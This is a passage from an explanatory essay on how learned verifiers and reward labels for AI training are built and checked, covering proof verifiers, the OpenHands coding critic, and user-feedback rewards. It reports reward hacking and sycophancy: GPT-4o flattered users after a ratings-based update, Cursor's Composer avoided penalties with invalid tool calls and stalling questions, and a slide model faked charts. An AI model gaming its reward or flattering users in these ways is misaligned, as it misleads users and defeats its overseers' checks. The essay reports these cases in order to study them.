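Shao and colleagues write that quality checks showed the automatic labels "aligned well with expert judgments", but they give no agreement rate. They also don't report how many proofs or analyses the experts marked, how often two experts agreed, or what values of *n*, *m* and *k* they used, and the appendix contains only prompts. Readers therefore can't work out how much expert labour the system needed or how many of its automatic labels were wrong.

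Expert agreement matters because experts make mistakes. Nie and colleagues re-examined Hard2Verify, a benchmark in which mathematicians with doctoral-level training had labelled every step, and found that five of the 42 solutions marked valid were not. A human expert confirmed the changes. One of the five solutions relied on a theorem that doesn't exist.

Some later projects do check their verifiers against human judgment. *QED* (2026), a paper on a system that attempts open research problems, reports that a GPT-5.5 verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs and that experts upheld all 17. With so few accepted proofs, the false-acceptance rate could still be as high as about 16%, and the result does not show how many of the 197 rejected proofs were correct.

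*Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) sets out a more complete test. Annotators mark responses without seeing the verifier's judgments. Comparing their marks with those judgments gives the share of accepted responses that are wrong and the share of rejected responses that are right. The paper also measures agreement between the annotators. For DeepSeek, the most useful sample would be proofs that the automatic system labelled 1, since these would include the proofs whose flaws it missed. If about 5% of those labels were wrong, a review of 200 proofs would measure the rate to within about three percentage points.

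### ProofVerifier: audits by slice

In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team based at Peking University, built such human checks into the labelling itself. They had DeepSeek-R1 judge each proof three times and GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge it once each, and kept a proof only if all five verdicts agreed.

They then grouped the proofs into *slices*. The proofs in each slice shared a problem source, a prompting method and the model that wrote them. People audited a small sample from each slice in three rounds. The team discarded the whole slice unless the auditors agreed with at least 75% of the unanimous verdicts in the first round, 80% in the second and 90% in the third.

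Of 30 slices, 18 passed, with an average agreement of 94.3%. The true figure is probably a little lower, because each audit covered only about 30 proofs and some slices will have passed by luck. The audits took less than 100 hours, while the team estimates that marking all of the roughly 20,900 training examples by hand would have taken at least 1,200.

The 12 rejected slices show how often different models can make the same mistake. Even when all five verdicts on a proof matched, people agreed with them only 50% to 87% of the time, depending on the slice. In one slice of rewritten solutions from the USA Mathematical Olympiad, the models unanimously rejected 13 proofs, nine of which people considered correct. If five independent judges were each right 75% of the time, about the accuracy the team measured for GPT-5-mini and Gemini, a unanimous verdict would be right 99.6% of the time.

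Discarding whole slices keeps such labels out of training, but it also narrows the training data's coverage. One prompting method hides key steps of a correct proof and has a model fill them in, which produces subtle errors like the ones people make. All four slices made this way from OlympiadBench problems failed the audit, so the verifier trained on fewer examples of some of the flaws that are hardest for models to judge.

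Training still raised the verifiers' accuracy on 238 human-labelled proofs, from 72.5% to 82.4% for the 32-billion-parameter version and from 71.6% to 76.8% for the 8-billion-parameter version. An earlier verifier, trained from the same base model on about 3,000 human-labelled proofs, scored 64.6% on this set. But on the earlier project's test set, it scored 82.0% and ProofVerifier scored 75.7%. Each verifier did better on proofs resembling its own training data, so the comparison doesn't establish which kind of label is better.

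Like DeepSeek's first verifier, ProofVerifier is rewarded only for its verdict. Because garbled or repetitive analyses often appeared shortly before training collapsed, the team added a language model that withholds the reward for such analyses, without checking the mathematics.

### AdvancedMathBench: rewards for matching an expert's reasons

Kong and colleagues, whose benchmark contains the 888 annotated proofs, also trained a verifier on about 2,000 expert annotations. The experts analysed each proof from beginning to end, separated repairable errors from the first fatal one, and suggested corrections. During training, GPT-OSS-120B compares the verifier's output with the expert's analysis and rewards it for matching both the verdict and the reasons.

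Here the model that checks the analysis is given the flaws the expert found, so it can penalise a missed flaw as well as an invented one. Its assessments of the verifier's output matched human ones 96.7% of the time. DeepSeek's meta-verifier has no expert analysis to compare against, which makes its task harder but lets it work on proofs that no expert has read.

The team tested each addition to the verifier's training on 94 held-out proofs. The balanced score combines the two accuracies the same way F1 does on ProcessBench.

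| Version | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Reward for verdict and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| With more expert annotations | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| With repaired proofs added | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| With eight passes that must all accept | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |

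Rewarding the reasons raised the balanced score by 2.6 points, which is not much on such a small test. Adding more expert annotations lowered the score. The team had selected difficult proofs for the experts, and most contained errors, so the verifier became too ready to reject proofs.

The largest gain, 12.7 points, came from about 1,200 valid proofs that no expert had marked. Models revised flawed proofs using the experts' suggested corrections, and the team kept the revisions that strong models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 accepted. The experts' corrections therefore helped produce new training examples as well as judge old ones, although the labels on the new examples depend on the models that accepted them.

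## Traces of real use: the OpenHands critic

Developers who use a coding agent judge its work when they decide which changes to keep, correct or throw away, whereas experts who mark proofs do so only to produce labels. The developers' decisions leave records that can be used to train a verifier with little extra effort. These records also cover qualities that tests miss, since a patch can pass every test and still be too convoluted for a developer to want it.

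In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier on records of people using OpenHands, a coding agent made by the company of the same name. They call the verifier a critic, but unlike CriticGPT, it returns scores instead of written comments.

### From conversations to labels

On a benchmark, an agent usually gets one request and works alone until it finishes. Real users reply, correct the agent and change their minds, so one conversation can contain both good and bad work. Wang and colleagues therefore split each conversation into *segments*, which start with a user's message and end when the agent signals that it has finished. Their 38,241 conversations contain 151,837 segments, about four each.

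The outcome labels come from *pull requests*, which are proposals to change a project. A pull request consists of *commits*, or saved batches of changes. A program searches the output of the agent's tools for the identifiers of new commits and matches them to the commits in the pull request. If the evidence is ambiguous, the segment gets no label.

One type of label records whether the project merged the pull request. Every segment linked to the pull request gets the same label, even if later work overwrote its code. The other type, *code survival*, gives each segment its own score:

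$$\text{survival} = \frac{\text{lines from the segment's commits that remain in the final merged changes}}{\text{all lines that those commits added or modified}}$$

Suppose a segment produced two commits. The first changed 80 lines, of which 60 remain in the final version, and the second changed 20, of which 10 remain. The segment's survival score is 70/100, or 0.70. If the developer deleted everything from another segment before merging, that segment scores 0. Both segments still get a positive merge label.

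A line survives only if the same text remains in the same file. If a developer moves a good function to another file, its lines count as lost.

Only 5,349 segments (4%) have a survival label and 9,750 (6%) have a merge label. The labelled segments are not a random sample. A segment gets no survival label if the agent commits nothing, either because it was answering a question or because it failed badly, so some of the worst failures are missing from the outcome data.

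### The 24 features

To also use the unlabelled segments, the team wrote a rubric of 24 features. They asked OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to read samples of real conversations and SWE-Gym attempts and propose patterns that distinguish success from failure. Experts then merged, split and redefined the proposals.

Thirteen features describe the agent's mistakes, such as misunderstanding the request, skipping tests, or repeating a failed action at least three times. Nine describe the user's reply, including its overall sentiment, corrections, and requests to undo work. The other two record infrastructure failures.

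o3 annotated every segment. It saw the agent's work and the user's next message, if there was one, but not the merge or survival label. Its instructions decide many borderline cases in advance. For example, a request to commit the code does not count as a change of direction, and o3 should mark a feature absent when it is unsure.

| Label | What comes from real use | What the designers decided |
|---|---|---|
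| Merge | Whether the project accepted the changes | To give every linked segment the same label |
| Survival | Which lines remained | How to link commits, match lines and turn the score into a training target |
| Features | The agent's work and the user's replies | Which 24 features to record, how to define them, and which model annotates them |

Fifteen of the features apply even when the user does not reply, so the 150,290 training segments have more than 2.2 million feature labels but only 4,266 survival labels. Most of the critic's training labels are therefore a language model's judgments of real conversations. The paper reports no human check of these judgments. It measures only how well the critic reproduces them on new segments, where its average AUC is 0.78.

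The features correlated much more strongly with benchmark results than with real outcomes. On SWE-bench, the success rate was 21 percentage points lower when o3 marked the implementation incomplete. In real use, it was 1 point higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some supposed failures were even associated with slightly higher success rates, including repeated failed actions (6 points) and risky actions without permission (5 points). This might be because longer tasks give an agent more chances to make these mistakes and also produce more code worth keeping, but the analysis does not control for task size.

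Success was 13 points lower after users asked the agent to remove or undo work, but user frustration made no measurable difference. Developers who complain about an agent apparently still keep its code about as often as those who don't.

### Benchmark training and real outcomes

The critic is a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, trained to predict the features and the outcome together. It can read at most 64,000 tokens and drops the earliest text when a segment is longer. This truncation affects more than a tenth of the real segments and can remove the user's original request.

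The team trained several versions of the critic and tested them on real segments from 386 held-out conversations. They also tested how well each version picked the best of eight attempts on SWE-bench Verified, using only the 148 problems on which some attempts succeeded and others failed, because selection makes no difference on the rest.

| Training data and target | AUC on real outcomes | Best of 8 on SWE-bench |
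|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym only | 0.48 merge, 0.45 survival | 45.6% |
| Merge, without features | 0.64 | 57.1% |
| Merge, with features | 0.58 | 72.1% |
| Survival, without features | 0.65 | 63.6% |
| Survival with features, only a score of 1 is a success | 0.69 | 73.8% |
| Survival with features, 0.5 or above is a success | 0.54 | 72.1% |
| Survival with features, predicting the exact score | 0.51 | 45.6% |
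| Random choice | 0.50 | 57.9% |

The critic trained only on SWE-Gym did slightly worse than guessing on real outcomes. OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) attributes this to the difference between passing tests and satisfying a developer whose goals may change during the conversation. That is plausible, but the critic also did worse than random selection on SWE-bench, where success means passing tests. The result may partly reflect too little data. The critic had only 4,238 training trajectories, and in SWE-RM's experiments, verifiers trained on fewer than 5,000 could make worse choices when they had more attempts to choose from. Training on an equally large set of benchmark trajectories would separate the two explanations.

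With an AUC of 0.69, the best critic is useful but far from reliable. The test set has 1,083 survival labels, so chance could change the AUC by about 0.03 in either direction. The AUC is also the highest among several versions compared on the same test set, so it is probably a little too high.

Adding the features did not consistently help the critic predict real outcomes. For merge labels, it lowered the AUC from 0.64 to 0.58. For survival labels, the result depended on how the designers converted the score into a target. The segment with a survival score of 0.70 counts as a failure under the strictest rule and a success under the rule with a threshold of 0.5. When the critic predicts the exact score, the target is 0.70. Only the strictest rule gave a higher AUC than training without the features.

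Wang and colleagues conclude that survival is a better training label than merging, citing the AUCs of 0.69 and 0.58. But without the features, the AUCs were nearly the same, at 0.65 and 0.64. They also scored each critic against its own type of outcome, so the AUCs for the two labels come from different tests.

### Better at choosing an agent than an attempt?

The features helped much more with selection on SWE-bench. With survival labels, they raised the success rate from 63.6% to 73.8%, and with merge labels from 57.1% to 72.1%. Over all 500 problems, the best critic reached 77.8%, compared with 73.2% for random choice.

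But four of the eight attempts came from an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four from an agent using Claude Opus 4.5. When the best critic chose among four attempts by the same agent, it beat random choice by only 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus. The version with a threshold of 0.5 gained 1.8 points for Sonnet and lost 1.2 for Opus, but it gained 14.2 when it chose among all eight attempts.

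This suggests that much of the improvement comes from recognising which agent is more likely to have succeeded on a problem. This is useful for a developer who runs several agents, but less so for one who wants the best of several attempts by a single agent. Comparing the critic with a rule that always chooses an attempt by the stronger agent would show how much the critic adds.

The team also tested early stopping, where the system accepts the first attempt that scores above 0.5. The best critic beat random choice by 17.7 points while using an average of 1.35 attempts instead of eight. But the critic trained only on SWE-Gym also gained 12.9 points, even though it did worse than random choice in the best-of-8 test. The early-stopping gain is therefore hard to take as evidence that a critic scores attempts accurately.

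### Selecting examples for an agent to imitate

Wang and colleagues also used the critic to choose real segments for fine-tuning a coding agent. They compared three sets of 3,673 segments: the critic's highest-scoring segments, segments whose code had survived completely, and a random sample.

The original agent solved 46.6% of SWE-bench Verified. It solved 46.2% after fine-tuning on the random sample, 47.8% after fine-tuning on the critic's selection, and 50.4% after fine-tuning on the surviving code. The critic's advantage over random selection was only eight problems out of 500. Selecting segments by actual code survival worked better, but those segments also had to contain an identifiable commit, while the other two sets were drawn from all the segments. Part of the difference may come from leaving out sessions that produced no code.

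The paper presents the critic as a possible reward for reinforcement learning but does not test it as one. The critic's selection results don't show how well it would work as a reward, because the two SWE-RM verifiers that were equally good at selection had opposite effects in training.

OpenHands already uses the critic in its product. Wang and Smith (2026) explain in *The Verification Stack* that a low score can stop a run or make the agent try again. Separate agents then review the code and run the software to catch problems the critic missed. Using the critic this way also affects future labels, because if it stops an attempt that would have succeeded, that code is never finished and no merge or survival label can correct the mistake.

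### Thumbs-up and the GPT-4o update

Wang and colleagues did not use users' ratings as outcome labels. They point out that a rating can reflect a superficial impression or an accidental click, and that users may not find a bug until later.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, or eager to please. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to reverse the update three days later.

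According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. A thumbs-down is often a useful sign that something went wrong, but ratings can favour agreeable answers. The update also included changes involving memory and newer data, and OpenAI believes that all these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI published no experiment that separates their effects, so we don't know how much the ratings contributed.

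A useful signal can have this effect. Suppose a user asks about a risky business plan, and the main reward gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while predicted user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main reward counts for 80% of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65, even if every user rates honestly.

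OpenAI missed the problem before release partly because its tests relied on similar feedback. In an A/B test, which compares versions using ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, a small group of users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test specifically for sycophancy and launched the model because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

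OpenAI said in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Merge and survival labels come later than a click, and developers have a reason to reject bad code because they may have to maintain it. That should make these labels less sensitive to flattery. But the critic's features include users' sentiment and frustration, so some of its training still depends on how people react in the moment.

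### Agents that learn from their users

Cursor goes further and uses developers' behaviour as a reward for its coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a system that collects users' responses, trains on them and can release a new version every five hours, so the labels are almost always recent. In an A/B test, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

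Composer also learned to exploit gaps in the reward. The team originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so on tasks where it was likely to fail, the model made an invalid call to avoid a penalty. The team fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Later, Composer started asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues noticed through monitoring that it was making fewer edits, and changed the reward again.

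An agent trained on survival scores could exploit a similar loophole. Segments without a commit have no survival label, so if training skipped them, the agent could avoid low scores by committing nothing when it was likely to fail. A learned critic can score these segments too, but the survival data contains no examples of their outcomes.

Users' feedback can also improve an agent without a verifier. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team labelled each span of an agent's work, from one request to the next, as positive, neutral or negative. Training an agent to imitate all the spans equally gave an average of 41.8% on three SWE-bench benchmarks. Leaving out the negative spans lowered the average to 37.2%, but keeping them with slightly less weight raised it to 44.4%, apparently because a bad response can contain many actions worth learning.

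The best method made positive spans more likely and negative spans less likely. On SWE-bench Verified, it scored 59.8%, compared with 54.2% for plain imitation. On an internal benchmark of software tasks, the score rose from 14.8% to 28.1%. These results are stronger evidence that user feedback helps in training than the critic's small fine-tuning gain is.

### Bugs that nobody notices

When developers keep code, that shows only that they found it acceptable at the time. If an agent adds a login page with a security hole and no reviewer notices, the project merges the code and every line may survive. Both labels mark the work as a success. As with tests that check too little, more data will not correct this error, and could even teach the critic to prefer code whose faults are hard to see.

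Some good code also gets a negative label, because code can go unused for reasons unrelated to its quality. A company may cancel a feature, or a reviewer may never get round to a pull request.

OpenHands' survival score only follows code until it is merged, so following it for longer would catch some of the bugs the score misses. But *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) points out that researchers have to decide how long to follow the code and how to identify who changes it. Studies of merged code have reached different conclusions about how well agents' code lasts and who maintains it. Code that nobody changes for a year might be reliable, or it might be unused.

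Merge decisions may also become less independent of other models. Wang and Smith report that in one of OpenHands' own projects, 90% of pull requests go through automated review, and when people review a pull request, the review bot has already commented 85% of the time. The bot may help reviewers find more bugs, but if they trust it too much, they will merge code with the kinds of bugs it misses, and that code will be labeled a success. Engineers could closely examine a random sample of code that survived in full to estimate how many hidden faults are in code labeled as successful.

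### Consent and privacy

Unlike paid annotators, people whose ordinary work is turned into labels may not know it. A developer who deletes an agent's code may not think of it as feedback, and a colleague who reviews the pull request may never have used the agent. The traces can also contain private code. The critic paper's impact statement discusses bias, reward hacking and poor transfer to other users, but not privacy.

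OpenHands' *Privacy Policy* (2025) says the company may use content and feedback from its services to train its models. The policy's section on users' choices covers marketing emails and online tracking but lists no way to opt out of training. Users can email the company to ask it to delete their data.

Other companies have different rules. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) lets individual users opt out of having their interactions used for AI training and excludes business accounts. OpenAI also offers an opt-out for ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, but *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that if people who have opted out rate a response, their feedback includes the entire conversation. Anthropic asks users of its coding agent, Claude Code, to rate sessions and sometimes to share the transcript, but says it cannot use either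 to train its models.

These rules also affect what the training data covers. If a developer trains a critic only on data from individual accounts, the data will include little code review from large companies, whose standards for security and maintenance may be quite different.

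## Whether hand-engineering has moved into data curation

The developers who used OpenHands left useful records through their ordinary work, but the researchers still had to decide how to turn those records into labels. Such decisions build a designer's understanding of a task into a system piece by piece, which is what people usually mean by hand-engineering. Learned verifiers were supposed to remove hand-engineering from reward design, but it may only have moved into how training data is made and selected.

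### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation have eventually beaten methods built on human knowledge of the domain, and by a large margin. Computation keeps getting cheaper, but researchers tend to work as if they will always have the same amount, so building in their own knowledge looks like the best way to make progress. This helps at first, but the gains later level off, and the built-in knowledge can get in the way of search and learning, the two methods that Sutton thinks keep improving with more computation.

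Sutton gives four examples. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of the game. About 20 years later, search and learning from self-play succeeded in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes. Sutton says human knowledge and computation need not conflict, but tend to in practice because time spent on one is time not spent on the other.

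All four of Sutton's examples are about finding good solutions, and he says little about who decides which solutions are good. In chess and Go, the rules decide. *Agentic Game Development as a Verifiable Trajectory Data Engine* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reinterprets the lesson in this light. It argues that learning could scale in games, code and mathematics because something already defined success, so the most efficient gains often come from better feedback. The paper is about building virtual worlds, where a game engine can check whether objects collide, but a developer has to judge whether a scene has the right mood.

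Labels can contain knowledge of how to reach a goal and knowledge of what the goal is. A label that marks one chess position as stronger than another contains knowledge of how to win, and more search could replace that label. A label that prefers a patient explanation to a curt one states part of the goal, which search cannot find without access to somebody's preferences. It is unclear whether Sutton would count labelling as hand-engineering. He credits modern speech recognition partly to "huge training sets", and people transcribed much of the speech in them.

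### The case that the work has moved

A hand-written reward rule is usually short enough to read and criticise. A learned verifier replaces it with protocols, rubrics, filters, test suites and recipes for making errors, all of which people write using their knowledge of the domain. Skywork's protocol specifies when annotators should search the web. DeepSeek's rubric awards half marks to a proof with a minor gap, and a second rubric covers the analyses of proofs. J1's chat pairs rely on someone's insight that a good answer to a slightly different request makes a plausible rejected answer.

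Small decisions about data can also matter as much as a badly chosen reward term. The two early SWE-RM verifiers differed only in their training trajectories, yet only one worked as a reward. The OpenHands critic's AUC fell by 0.15 when code counted as a success if half of it survived, instead of all of it. The teams could not have worked out the best settings in advance, so they trained several verifiers and compared them, much as an engineer tunes the weights in a hand-written reward.

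Faults may also be harder to find in curated data than in a written rule. Anyone who reads a rule that rewards the share of steps marked correct can guess that a policy will pad its solutions. But a preference for long answers is spread across thousands of labeled pairs, each of which may look reasonable by itself.

Companies now buy this kind of work as a product. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes training an NVIDIA model on five task sets from the data vendor Surge AI, one at a time. On the AutomationBench benchmark, the original model often acted without finding the data or the rule that a task depended on. After training on the vendor's tool-use tasks, the share of benchmark tasks on which it never opened the inbox or Slack fell from 74.3% to 41.2%. The training algorithm was general, and what the model learned presumably depended on how experts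 had built the tasks.

### The case that learned verifiers save work

A defender of learned verifiers can accept most of this and still think that people have much less to do. Judging an example is often far easier than writing a rule that judges every example, as with the simulated robot that learned backflips from human comparisons. DeepSeek's rubric for proofs fits in a few sentences because the experts who apply it can already recognise a gap in a proof. Writing a program to do that would be a research project.

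Labels can also serve tasks that the labellers never saw. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model after its initial pretraining, uses an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model as its reward for open-ended quality and collects no new annotations. Fewer than 20 annotators on one project therefore provided the standard for another, which an answer key could not have done. Some manual work remains, because the recipe also includes a hand-written penalty for length. *Rufus-Air* also analyses how the reward model scored different datasets, and reports one with very long responses where both answers in each pair received high scores.

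A learned verifier can also handle answers that no rule anticipated. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report from StepFun, compares model-based verifiers with a standard program for matching mathematical answers. Over 450 steps of reinforcement learning on science and mathematics tasks, the model-based verifiers produced results 2.0% better on average.

The last argument, which is closest to Sutton's own, is that computation should take over more of the annotation as it gets cheaper. People would write the standard once for models to apply millions of times. Computation already does part of this work. ScalePRM replaced an answer key with 16 checks per solution, and DeepSeek's system labelled its own proofs in the last two rounds of training.

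It is unclear, though, how many tasks one set of labels can cover. In the JURIST experiments, a general Skywork reward model was only about two points better than random at choosing between programs. Labels that cover "many tasks" may still leave out the one a developer cares about.

### Rewards from the environment

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) object to human labels for a different reason. When an expert rates a health plan or a proposed experiment before anyone has tried it, the rating is a prediction about consequences. They call this "human prejudgement". An agent that trains on such ratings cannot discover a strategy that the expert undervalues, however much computation it has. They prefer to reward agents for measured consequences, such as exam results for a tutor, or resting heart rate and sleep for a health assistant.

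People can still provide these rewards. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it tasted good has measured a consequence, whereas an expert who reads the recipe can only predict one. By this standard, test results are better grounded than Skywork's preferences, although people choose which consequences to test. Code survival falls in between, because developers have seen the code but usually decide whether to merge it before most of its bugs could appear. The objection is weaker for proofs, because a careful reader can tell whether a proof is valid without waiting for anything to happen.

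The best example in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes formal proofs. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. But most tasks have nothing like a proof checker.

For a broader goal such as "improve my fitness", Silver and Sutton sketch a neural network that selects and combines signals from the environment, perhaps heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's satisfaction would then be used to fine-tune the network, so a little human data could guide a lot of learning. This network is a learned verifier whose labels come from users. Somebody would also have to decide which signals the network receives and check that the agent isn't exploiting them. The sycophantic GPT-4o update shows the risk of relying on users'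 satisfaction.

### The seven cases side by side

The cases differ in how much of the judging people still do and in whether anything outside the labelling process can reveal a mistake.

| Label source and main case | Who fixes the standard | Who applies it | Outside fact that can correct a label | What a new domain or stronger policy requires | Has computation replaced human work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
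| Human comparisons: Skywork-Reward-V2 | Authors of the labelling protocol | Annotators, then models | Web searches and program runs, for objective questions | New human-labelled pairs, ideally on new outputs | Partly; removing human guidance cost 4.8 points |
| Test results: SWE-RM | Developers who wrote the tests | A program | Further tests, or bugs found in use | Tests and a working environment for each project; new trajectories | Yes for labelling attempts, less for writing tests |
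| Step labels: PRM800K, Math-Shepherd, Qwen, ScalePRM | Researchers who define a wrong step | People, continuations or model judges | The final answer, which can hide a wrong step | A new definition of a good step; labels on harder solutions | Partly; ScalePRM's votes matched people on 89% of steps |
| Constructed pairs: J1 | Designers of the recipe | The recipe, carried out by a model | An answer key for mathematics, nothing for chat | A new kind of error for the domain; fresh pairs are cheap | Yes for making pairs; unproven for subtle differences in quality |
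| Model verdicts: Dockerless | Authors of the instructions, and the teacher's training | A teacher model | Test results for Dockerless; often nothing | A competent teacher, and for Dockerless a reference patch per task | Yes for running tests, where results came within 1.3 points on two benchmarks |
| Expert marks: DeepSeekMath-V2 | Authors of the rubric | Experts, then models | A formal proof or another expert reading | A new rubric and new marks; labels for subtler errors | Reported for the last two rounds, without an agreement rate |
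| Traces of use: OpenHands | Users, and researchers who interpret their actions | Users' decisions and a model annotator | Later bugs or removed code | A way to link outcomes to the agent's work; new traces | Partly; model-labelled features helped inconsistently |

In every case, people set at least part of the standard, and models or programs applied it to most of the outputs. Human work has therefore shifted from judging individual outputs to deciding how to judge them and which judgements to train on. This supports the relocation argument as a description, but it does not mean that people do as much work as before.

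The accounts also omit some of the work because other people had already done it. Open-source developers wrote most of the tests behind SWE-RM to protect their own projects, and OpenHands' users reviewed code because they needed the code. Neither group set out to train a verifier, and commissioning the same work would be expensive in a field that does not already produce it.

The biggest difference is whether a label can be corrected against an outside fact. Dockerless could discard a teacher model's verdict that disagreed with the tests. The developers of the Indian-language judge had no such check, so more computation would have produced more verdicts without showing whether Telugu speakers agreed with them. Models have replaced people in both settings, but only the Dockerless team could measure what it lost by the change.

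Stronger policies also make expert marks slower to produce, but they barely change the resources needed to produce J1's pairs. People keep producing new traces as they use the agent, but these traces cover a new domain only after the agent is working there.

### What developers disclose

Technical reports from model developers partly show how these choices are made in practice. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), from NVIDIA, lists three sources of training data for its generative verifier: the human choices in HelpSteer3, a subset of Chatbot Arena votes suitable for commercial use, and a synthetic safety set. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses this dataset and the same base model for its verifier, so one set of labels again serves more than one policy. It also adds hand-written reward terms, a length adjustment and a bonus for concise answers of good quality, to stop responses from growing longer.

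*Step 3.5 Flash* describes the data behind its generative verifier as "curated pairwise preference data". The preferences could have come from people, models or both. The verifier compares each response with a fixed reference. The developers also added another model, MetaRM, which improved results by 0.5% to 3% on each benchmark in a 200-step experiment.

*GLM-5* (2026), the report on Dockerless's teacher model, describes a mixture of hand-written rules, outcome reward models and generative verifiers. The model's developers also use responses written by human experts as examples of style, because they had seen that optimising only on model-written text leads to verbose and formulaic answers. Here the experts provide examples to imitate rather than verdicts.

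### Hand-written graders need the same work

If data curation counts as hand-engineering, it should be compared with all the work that goes into a hand-written grader, which is rarely just writing a rule. *CogEvol* (2026) describes a model that creates slides and interactive web pages for students. A vision-language model provides 60% of the reward for slides, and a rule engine that checks for problems such as overlapping elements provides the other 40%. The rule engine went through five versions, each closing a loophole that the policy had just learned to exploit. At one point the policy faked charts with styled text to avoid the rules for charts, so the developers penalized fake charts. They also found a bug in the order of two coordinate calculations that had given the rules too little influence on layout.

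A grader also needs suitable tasks. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) built 1,877 synthetic tasks about diagnosing faults in AI training runs, with answers marked by a program. In an early version, information attached to the prompts gave the answers away, and a simple keyword search got a perfect score. After they fixed the leak, the same search scored 0.296. They also aimed to make the tasks neither trivial nor impossibly hard, so that a mid-range model would score between 0.60 and 0.75.

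Even those tasks were poorly suited to a stronger policy, although the grader's verdicts were still correct. Once a small model had learned from 1,200 correct answers, it tended to repeat its remaining mistakes. On 95 of the 160 hard tasks it had not mastered, all three of its attempts got the same score. That left little training signal, which is probably why reinforcement learning then added only 0.22 points out of 100, too little to distinguish from zero.

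*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 50 papers on reinforcement learning for software and finds choices like these throughout. Its main advice is to start from the most reliable check the task allows. Developers should run the code when that takes little time or compute, and use similarity to a reference solution or a learned preference mainly to refine that signal. When nothing can run, as with a fragment of code, they have to rely on a proxy and should check that it tracks real success.

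Combining signals causes further trouble, because a fixed weighted sum, the most common method in the survey, can score a failing program above a correct one. Suppose a reward gives a program 0.4 for passing its tests and up to 0.6 for resembling the reference solution. A failing program with a similarity of 0.9 gets 0.54, while an unusual correct program with a similarity of 0.1 gets only 0.46. SWE-RM prevents this by giving a full point for passing the tests. Masud and colleagues recommend that papers report how sensitive their results are to the weights, how well each proxy agrees with the real check, and what happens when each part is removed. The same information would be useful for the data mixtures behind learned verifiers.

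Some developers use one kind of verifier as a backup for the other. In *AgentOmnia* (2026), which describes training for agents across many applications, a language model judges the trajectory whenever a rule-based check fails to run.

Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026), in *RLVE*, call this kind of work "environment engineering" and expect it to become as basic to language models as data engineering. They built 400 environments by hand. Each has an instruction template, a program that generates problems at a chosen difficulty, and a program that checks the answers. One generator picks a function, differentiates it and uses the derivative as an integration problem, so the checker never has to solve an integral. During training, the system moves to harder problems when the policy solves 90% of the hardest ones it is currently given.

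They also tried having leading language models build the environments, but found it hard to maintain quality without people. The instructions had to be unambiguous, the generators had to produce valid and varied problems, and the checkers had to handle any output a policy might produce. Models often failed to find tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check, because finding them usually takes expert knowledge.

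The main experiment started from a small model that had stopped improving on a dataset of about 136,000 problems. Training it in the 400 hand-built environments raised its average on six benchmarks by 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU hours. Continuing with the old dataset raised the average by 0.49 points in 3,600 GPU hours, so the new tasks helped more than extra computation on the old ones.

Zeng and colleagues also describe their environments as much cheaper than DeepMath-103K, a mathematics dataset that took about $138,000 and 127,000 GPU hours to build. Whether they are cheaper depends on how one prices the labor of making all 400 environments by hand, which they call "substantial human effort."

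### Does the work remain, grow or limit performance?

People who say that hand-engineering has moved may mean that human effort remains, that it grows with the number of tasks, or that it limits how good the system can get. These claims need different evidence.

All seven cases support the claim that human effort remains, but this is the weakest claim, since few people on either side expect human involvement to disappear. Yang and colleagues' survey of learning with less human supervision describes five levels, from a person judging every output to a loop in which policies, rewards and tasks develop together. At each successive level, people must do less work while the model learns, but even at the highest level they may have provided the goals, the initial data and the tools.

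Whether effort grows depends on what one counts. Let *F* be the work done once, *d* the work for each of *D* domains, and *t* the work for each of *T* tasks. The total is

$$H = F + dD + tT$$

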